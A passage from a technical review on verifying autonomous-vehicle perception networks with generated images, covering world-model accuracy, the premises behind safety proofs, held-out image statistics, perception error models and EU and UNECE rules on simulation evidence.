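| Performed the commanded manoeuvre | 33% | 54% |
| Average distance from the commanded path | 4.56 m | 2.35 m |
| Finished within 3 m of the commanded endpoint | 8% | 28% |
| Longest tested duration with average error within 1.8 m | 1.6 s | 3.2 s |

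Vista has better video scores than Epona, but Epona follows commands better. A Fréchet distance can therefore rank the worse simulator for testing a controller above the better one. Two models are too few to establish how common this is. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of world models, also questions the assumption that a better video score means a better simulator.

Neither model is accurate enough to judge lane keeping for long. Vista's average error is more than the width of a lane, which is about 3.6 m. Epona's 3.2 seconds cover about 44 m of driving at 50 km/h. Oefinger and colleagues also didn't check whether the other road users in the videos reacted as real ones would. A controller that is about to fail may well do something unusual, and the researchers expect the models to be least reliable for unusual actions because the training videos mostly show ordinary human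 driving.

*Inertial Video World Models* (2026) compares how often four versions of a robot controller opened or closed a drawer in a world model and in separate trials on real robots. They succeeded 13.9%, 55.6%, 58.3% and 69.4% of the time in the world model, and 0%, 63.0%, 79.7% and 87.1% of the time on real robots. The world model ranks the four versions correctly, which is enough for choosing between them, but it shows the weakest one sometimes succeeding, which never happened in the real trials. This kind of error undermines a safety argument because it hides real failures, whereas a safety argument can tolerate a simulator that is too harsh.

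*Hybrid Particle-Voxel Dynamics for Multimodal 3D World Simulation* (2026) likewise reports a high correlation between simulated and real success across three tasks, with 20 trials of each controller. Twenty trials are enough to see a trend but far too few for a safety claim, since 20 successes in a row are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 14%, at 95% confidence.

*PrimeSim* (2026) uses a programmed simulator as the reference for its comparison. Its new model's success rates for eight controllers differed from the simulator's by 2.8 percentage points on average. An adapted public video model underestimated the success rates of the three best controllers by 12 to 18 points. Agreement with a programmed simulator is useful, but a model that matches the simulator also shares its differences from reality.

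*World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) warns that controllers trained inside a world model may learn to exploit the model's mistakes, such as predicted contact between objects that didn't touch. Verifying such a controller in the same world model wouldn't reveal the problem, because the same mistakes would also favor the controller in the proof.

### Which errors can become parameters

Some errors in generated images follow a pattern that an engineer can describe and add to the input set, but others appear in some images and not others without following any rule.

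| Generator | Errors with a pattern | Irregular errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Programmed renderer | Missing effects, such as reflections; images that are too clean | Few, since the same scene and settings normally give the same image |
| Learned generator | Kinds of scene that the training images lacked, or that mode collapse removed | Changed labels and meaningless details at particular latent values |
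| Repainted simulator | A shift in style; dry-road grip in a snowy scene | A road that bends or widens in some frames |
| Reconstructed scene | Fixed lighting; errors that grow away from the recorded path | Missing thin objects; artefacts on surfaces that no photograph showed |
| Learned driving simulator | Drift from the commanded path; poor starts and stops | Wrong reactions to unfamiliar actions |

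The more precisely one can describe an error, the less work it adds to a proof. If the racing car's scanner can lose any five of its 21 rays, a proof has to cover 20,349 patterns of missing rays at every step. If the five lost rays are always neighbours, it has to cover only 17.

Irregular errors have no such compact description for a verifier to use. Pixel noise large enough to cover a misplaced lane edge would bring back the problems of the pixel ball. The alternative is to measure how often the errors occur on real examples, which gives a failure rate instead of a proof.

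## What has to be trusted in each case

A proof about generated images is one step in an argument that a vehicle is safe in use. Most of the other steps are claims about the world, which a verifier can't prove.

### From "proved for all s in S" to "safe in use"

Suppose a network estimates a car's position in its lane, and the property Φ requires the estimate to be within 20 cm of the true position recorded in s. The argument then has five premises:

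1. For every s in S, the network satisfies Φ on every image within a distance r of g(s). (Proved.)
2. The verifier made no mistake, and the network in the car computes the same outputs as the one in the proof. (Not proved.)
3. For each situation the car meets, some s in S describes it correctly. (Not proved.)
4. The camera's image of that situation is within r of g(s). (Not proved.)
5. The car stays safe as long as the network satisfies Φ. (Sometimes proved, but only for a simplified model of how the car moves.)

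If all five premises hold, the car is safe. If g also has latent values, premise 1 has to cover all the allowed values, while premise 4 needs only one that gives a close enough image.

Most of the proofs described so far, including the one about taxiing, have no margin, so r is 0. Premise 4 then requires real images to match generated ones exactly, which almost never happens. Anyone who relies on such a proof also assumes, without proof, that the differences don't matter.

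Premise 2 can fail because computers round numbers. In the common 32-bit format, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 when computed from left to right, but 1 if the computer subtracts before adding the 1. A verifier and a car's processor that add the same terms in different orders can therefore get slightly different outputs. A small extra margin in Φ allows for this. A larger risk is verifying the wrong version of the network. Engineers often compress a network's weights from 32 bits to 8 before installing it, and the compressed network needs its own proof.

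Premises 2 and 5 are much the same for every kind of generator, but premises 3 and 4 rest on different assumptions for a programmed renderer than for a learned generator.

| Generator | Unproved premise | How it can fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Programmed | The parameter ranges are complete | The car drives at night, and the ranges include only daytime |
| Programmed | The physical model is adequate | A wall reflects the light, and the model has no reflections |
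| Programmed | The code is correct | A setting for light rain draws a dry road |
| Programmed | The renderer in the proof matches the engine and the camera | The proof omits a step that the camera applies to every pixel |
| Learned | The training images represent use | All the images come from one stretch of runway |
| Learned | The fitted model covers the training images | The generator draws only the gaps between painted dashes |
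| Learned | The labels are right | The generator receives 1 m and draws the marking at 1.2 m |

A learned generator trained on simulator images, such as the one in the taxiing proof, depends on the simulator's assumptions as well as its own. A reconstructed scene also depends on both kinds of assumptions. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) calls the soundness of such scenes an open question.

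### Reviewing a renderer one premise at a time

Different people can check the four premises of a programmed renderer, using different evidence. Safety engineers can compare the parameter ranges with accident reports. A camera specialist can photograph a test chart under a known lamp and compare the result with the brightness formula. A programmer can test the code on cases with known answers, such as the patch of lane paint that should appear 50 pixels to the right of the image centre. If one check fails, the team can correct that part and keep most of the evidence for the others, but it must rerun the proof.

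Each assumption in a written model appears separately on the page, so a careful reader can also find faults without running the model. One example is the mismatch over triangle colours in the CamVerif paper.

In a learned generator, the same weights determine the geometry, the lighting and the objects. When an image is wrong, it is often unclear whether the training images lacked that case, the fitting failed or a label was wrong. Retraining to correct one error can also change other images anywhere in the set. Reviewers can inspect the training images and their labels, but there is no reasoning from those images to the weights for them to check, so they have to judge the finished generator by a sample of its output.

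A renderer's complete output also needs testing, because parts that each pass review can still produce wrong images together. For example, one module might measure angles clockwise and another anticlockwise.

### Matching the proof's renderer to the engine and the camera

The renderers inside proofs are much simpler than the engines that engineers use for testing. Let g₀ be the simple renderer, g₁ the engine and x the real image. Then

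‖x − g₀(s)‖ ≤ ‖x − g₁(s)‖ + ‖g₁(s) − g₀(s)‖

The last term is easy to measure because a computer can draw both images for millions of values of s. Measuring the term before it requires photographs taken at known positions.

Rounding is one of the smallest differences. In a proof, a pixel can usually take any value between 0 and 1, while a camera rounds to one of 256 levels. Rounding changes the value by at most half a level, or about 0.002. A pixel ball of that radius around each generated image covers the rounding error. The smallest balls in the newest competition benchmark have twice that radius.

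Other steps in the camera matter much more:

- **Brightness curve.** Cameras usually store brightness on a curve. In the most common encoding, a surface that sends half the maximum light has a stored value of about 188 out of 255, not 128. A proof that leaves out the curve covers the wrong greys.
- **Edges.** A simple renderer may colour each pixel by whatever lies at its centre, while an engine may blend the colours on both sides of an edge. Where a straight edge separates black from white, the two can differ by 0.5 even though both work as intended.
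- **Resizing.** Suppose a white line one pixel wide crosses a black road, and the software shrinks the image to a quarter of its width. If it averages neighbouring pixels, the line becomes a dark grey of 0.25. If it keeps every fourth pixel, the line either stays white or disappears.

The taxiing study also shifted the average brightness of every image to 0.5. An aircraft that uses the verified network has to process its images in exactly the same way, or the proof doesn't apply to them.

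One could make g₀ short enough to prove its code correct. NNLander-VeriF's camera is a reasonable candidate because it applies one fixed calculation to every pixel. The proof would show that the code follows the geometry, but not that black-and-white geometry is an adequate model of a runway.

The largest differences come from whatever g₀ leaves out. If the engine draws the aircraft's shadow and g₀ has no shadows, the two images can differ widely over hundreds of pixels, which is too much for any useful margin r. Engineers can find such differences by comparing the two renderers before taking any photographs.

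### What 10,000 held-out images can show

For a learned generator, the main evidence for premise 4 is a test on held-out real images. For each image, engineers measure the true s, then keep s fixed at that value while they search the latent values for a generated image within r of the real one. If s could vary during the search, a photograph taken 1 m from the lane marking could match a generated image labelled 1.2 m, and the test would miss the labelling error.

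Suppose n independent held-out images all lie within r of the set. Let p be the chance that a new image does not, which counts as a miss. The chance of seeing no misses in n images is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For 10,000 images, the limit is about 3 × 10⁻⁴. A camera that takes ten images a second could then have a miss about every five and a half minutes on average.

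| Held-out images, with no misses | Upper limit on p | Average time between misses at that limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 3 × 10⁻³ | 33 seconds |
| 10,000 | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.6 minutes |
| 1 million | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 9.3 hours |
| 100 million | 3 × 10⁻⁸ | 39 days |

These are the highest rates consistent with the evidence, and the true rate may be much lower. If 5 of the 10,000 images were misses, the limit would rise to about 1.05 × 10⁻³, or one miss every 95 seconds.

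A miss means only that the proof doesn't apply to that image. The network may still give a good answer, and even one bad answer may do no harm if the answer for the next image corrects it. But a sample with no misses can't show how often the network fails when a miss occurs.

The same photographs could test the network directly. If it satisfies Φ on all 10,000, its failure rate is below 3 × 10⁻⁴ at the same confidence, without any generator or proof. So the proof doesn't improve the limit on the average failure rate, but it helps in two other ways. The distance from a photograph to the generated set doesn't depend on the network, so engineers who retrain the network need a new proof but no new photographs. The proof also covers every s equally. If the car starts to spend more time at an angle that was rare in the photographs, premise 1 still holds there, and only premise 4 needs checking.

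The calculation requires g and S to stay fixed. If engineers widen the latent range until all 10,000 images fit, they have used those images to build the set and need new ones for the test. They may still set r to the largest distance in the sample. The limit on p stays the same as long as they change nothing else and the proof covers the resulting margin.

### Correlated images and changed conditions

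Successive camera images are nearly identical. At ten images a second, 10,000 images come from less than 17 minutes of driving, perhaps on one road in one kind of light. If a fault affects whole drives, the number of drives matters more than the number of images.

Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues collected 181,000 data points about an object detector from 500 simulated runs for *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025). If a coverage test of that size found no misses and every image were independent, the limit on p would be 0.0017%. If the images within each run always succeeded or failed together, there would be only 500 independent results, and the limit would be 0.6%, about 360 times as high.

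Real data would usually fall somewhere between the two. A common approximation for the number of independent images is

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of images in each run and ρ is the correlation between misses in the same run. With 362 images per run and ρ = 0.1, the 181,000 images are worth about 4,900. But a sample without misses can't be used to estimate ρ, because it contains no examples of how misses cluster.

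Clustering also matters in use. An average of one miss every 5.6 minutes could mean 100 consecutive misses every 9.3 hours, in which case the car would steer for ten seconds by images that the proof does not cover.

The limit can be wrong if conditions differ from those in the photographs. Suppose 1% of driving takes place in snow, none of the photographs were taken in snow, and every snowy image is a miss. The overall miss rate is then at least 1%, or 33 times the limit from 10,000 images. More photographs of dry roads would lower the calculated limit without changing the real rate. A new camera, a dirty lens or fresh lane paint could cause the same problem.

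Testing each condition separately helps. To get the same limit for each of 14 types of weather, engineers would need 140,000 independent images in total. They would also need a list of conditions to sample from. A scene program already contains such a list, so it can be useful even for testing a learned generator.

### Modelling perception errors without images

Since a good test needs real images with labels anyway, another option is to leave out the generator and model the network's errors directly. Mitra and colleagues describe methods that replace the camera and the network with a table that gives the probability of each possible network estimate for each true state. A program then combines the table with the vehicle's motion to compute the chance of an accident.

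Researchers built such a table for TaxiNet from 11,108 labelled images, after dividing the aircraft's position into five ranges and its heading into three. For one heading range, the network reported the correct range on 4,748 of 7,035 images, so the table lists the probability of a correct answer there as 67.5%. The program could compute the chance of leaving the taxiway within 30 steps in less than 0.1 seconds. The network's size did not affect the calculation, which used only the network's recorded answers. TaxiNet takes colour images of 360 × 200 pixels, while the taxiing proof with a GAN used greyscale images of 8 × 16 pixels.

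The result is an average, not a guarantee for every image. It holds only if the labelled images are independent and representative, and conditions stay the same. Such a model also draws each step's error independently. If the chance of a bad estimate is 10%, the chance of five in a row is then 1 in 100,000. But if a shadow causes the error and stays in view for all five steps, the chance is closer to 1 in 10. Mitra and colleagues list models that track errors over time as future work.

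Percentages from a limited sample are also uncertain, so Cleaveland and colleagues use ranges of probabilities instead. They studied a car that brakes when its detector sees an obstacle, and built their model in three steps:

1. They divide the distance to the obstacle into bins, for example 5 m wide.
2. For each bin, they calculate a confidence interval for the detection rate. This extends the held-out calculation to samples that include failures.
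3. They widen each interval, because the detector may work better at one end of the bin than at the other. They fit a smooth curve to all the data and widen the interval by the amount the curve changes across the bin.

A model checker, a program that examines every possible behaviour of a model, then finds the worst collision rate that these intervals allow.

More bins require more data, partly because all the intervals must be correct at the same time. With 42 bins, 95% confidence overall requires about 99.9% confidence in each. If 1,000 images in one bin contained no failures, the upper limit on that bin's failure rate would be about 0.7% at 99.9% confidence, compared with 0.3% at 95%.

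Cleaveland and colleagues tested the method in the driving simulator CARLA. The car started 50 m from a parked car at 20 m/s and crashed in 330 of 500 runs. For every bin width they tried, the calculated range contained the 95% confidence interval for the true rate. The range from a model that used plain percentages never did. The guarantee depends on the third step widening the intervals enough, which Cleaveland and colleagues assume and leave to future work to study theoretically.

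Peper and colleagues add a check for changed conditions. They collect data in the new environment and calculate the probability that the error rates there still lie within the original intervals. In a simulated navigation task, this score was between 0.65 and 0.78 in four unchanged environments. It was 0 in ten environments where the position estimates were shifted by 2.45 units or more. Peper and colleagues left out smaller shifts, which they couldn't clearly classify as changed or unchanged, so the results don't show how well the check works on the hardest cases. The score is the median over all the states, so the model may fit much worse in up to half of them.

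These two 2025 papers used simulated data, so their results still have a realism gap. The approach avoids that gap only with labelled images from real use, which Mitra and colleagues note are expensive to collect. It also can't find a narrow fault that none of the images reveal, and engineers have to rebuild the table whenever they retrain the network.

### Errors that the generator and the network share

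A proof and a held-out test can both succeed when the generator, the network and the test labels share an error. Suppose someone measured the camera's mounting position wrongly, so every position label is 20 cm too low. A network trained on these labels gives estimates that are 20 cm too low, and a generator trained on them draws the view from 20 cm further across than requested. When a verifier joins the two, the errors cancel and the estimate matches the requested position. Held-out images from the same collection have the same wrong labels, so the held-out test passes too. Only an independent measurement of the car's position would reveal the error.

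Missing images have a similar effect. If the training data contain no cyclists at night, the network may fail to detect them and the generator probably can't draw them. Suppose the generator can't draw 1% of the situations that occur in use, and the network fails in 1% of them. If the two problems are unrelated, both occur in about 0.01% of situations, and a verifier would find nearly all kinds of failure. If both result from the same missing photographs, they could overlap in the full 1%, and the verifier would find none of the failures.

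The competition's cGAN benchmark is an extreme case because its generator and the network under test were trained together. The best protection is to train the generator on separate data, ideally from another camera and with labels from another source. Engineers who retrain the network on a generator's counterexamples also need a second, separately built generator, because the network may have adapted to the first one's peculiarities.

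A programmed renderer can also share errors with the network it is used to verify. For example, if a network is trained in a simulator without reflections and then verified in the same simulator, both training and verification leave out reflections.

A programmed model can also omit something its reviewers never considered. A reviewer could have approved every formula in the racing car's scanner model without thinking of reflective surfaces, whereas the later model could learn about the missing rays from recorded scans. This advantage of learned models is limited to events that happened during recording. A hazard that occurs once in 10,000 hours has about a 1% chance of appearing in 100 hours of driving. Someone who reads about the hazard in an accident report can add it directly to a programmed renderer.

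Engineers still need a held-out test after reviewing the premises. The test's calculation doesn't depend on how the generator g was made, so they can apply it to a programmed renderer just as they would to a learned generator.

### What authorities ask of simulation evidence

The European Union accepts simulation as part of the evidence for approving fully automated vehicles. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) requires manufacturers to show that their "virtual toolchain", the simulation programs and models they use, is credible. The rules address simulated tests, but a proof about generated images depends on the same kind of model. The regulation doesn't distinguish between programmed and learned models, but some of its requirements suit programmed ones much better.

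| Requirement | For a programmed renderer | For a learned generator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Justify the modelling assumptions | Explain what the physics leaves out | Explain the choice of training data, since few other assumptions are explicit |
| Test for numerical and logical flaws | Compare the output with exact solutions | Test the software that runs the weights, which doesn't test what the weights do |
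| Estimate numerical errors, including rounding | Follow the error through each stage | Follow the error through each layer |
| Document how the parameters were fitted | Cover a few quantities, such as lens distortion | Cover up to millions of weights |
| Show that the match with reality is good enough for the test | Compare with real images | Compare with real images |

Manufacturers also have to quantify the uncertainty in the results and add safety margins where necessary. One suggested method is to compare the outputs of different modelling approaches, which could help reveal shared errors. The manufacturer must record which version of the toolchain produced each result. The approval authority assesses the documents and may carry out physical tests.

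The credibility rules apply to "any simulation model or virtual toolchain", so they don't exclude learned generators, but none of the requirements is specific to such generators. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended the regulation in March 2026, mainly to add rules for automated parking, and left the credibility rules unchanged.

The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) forum that sets international vehicle rules adopted a regulation for driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers that use virtual tests must validate the virtual environment. The draft regulation relied more on safety management, the manufacturer's safety argument and monitoring in service than on fixed tests with a pass mark, according to the meeting reports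 in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Monitoring could reveal a false premise after approval, for example if cars often meet a situation that no s in S describes.

Manufacturers submit simulated results to Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings for new cars. Euro NCAP then randomly selects some of the cases and repeats them with a real car (Euro NCAP, 2025), so a manufacturer can't tune its simulation to just the cases that will be checked. A similar procedure would work for an input set. An assessor could choose values of s at random, photograph those situations and measure the distance from the photographs to the generated images.

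Much of this approach predates automated driving. SVS FEM's *Simulation Credibility* (2026), a conference presentation, traces credibility assessment to NASA-STD-7009, a standard for models and simulations. The standard rates a simulation on several factors, including the quality of its input data, its agreement with real measurements and its users' qualifications. These ratings help decision-makers judge how far to rely on the results, but they don't give a probability that the results are wrong.

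The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published guidance on machine learning since 2021, mainly for the learned component that flies on the aircraft. Developers have to define the operating conditions and show that their data are complete and representative of them. The same requirements would be a sensible starting point for a learned generator, since the first assumption in using one is that its training images represent the conditions of use.

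International guidance on AI in vehicles is still in preparation. GlobalAutoRegs reports that a UN working group is collecting definitions and examples of AI in vehicle safety systems and plans to submit its reference document in June 2027.
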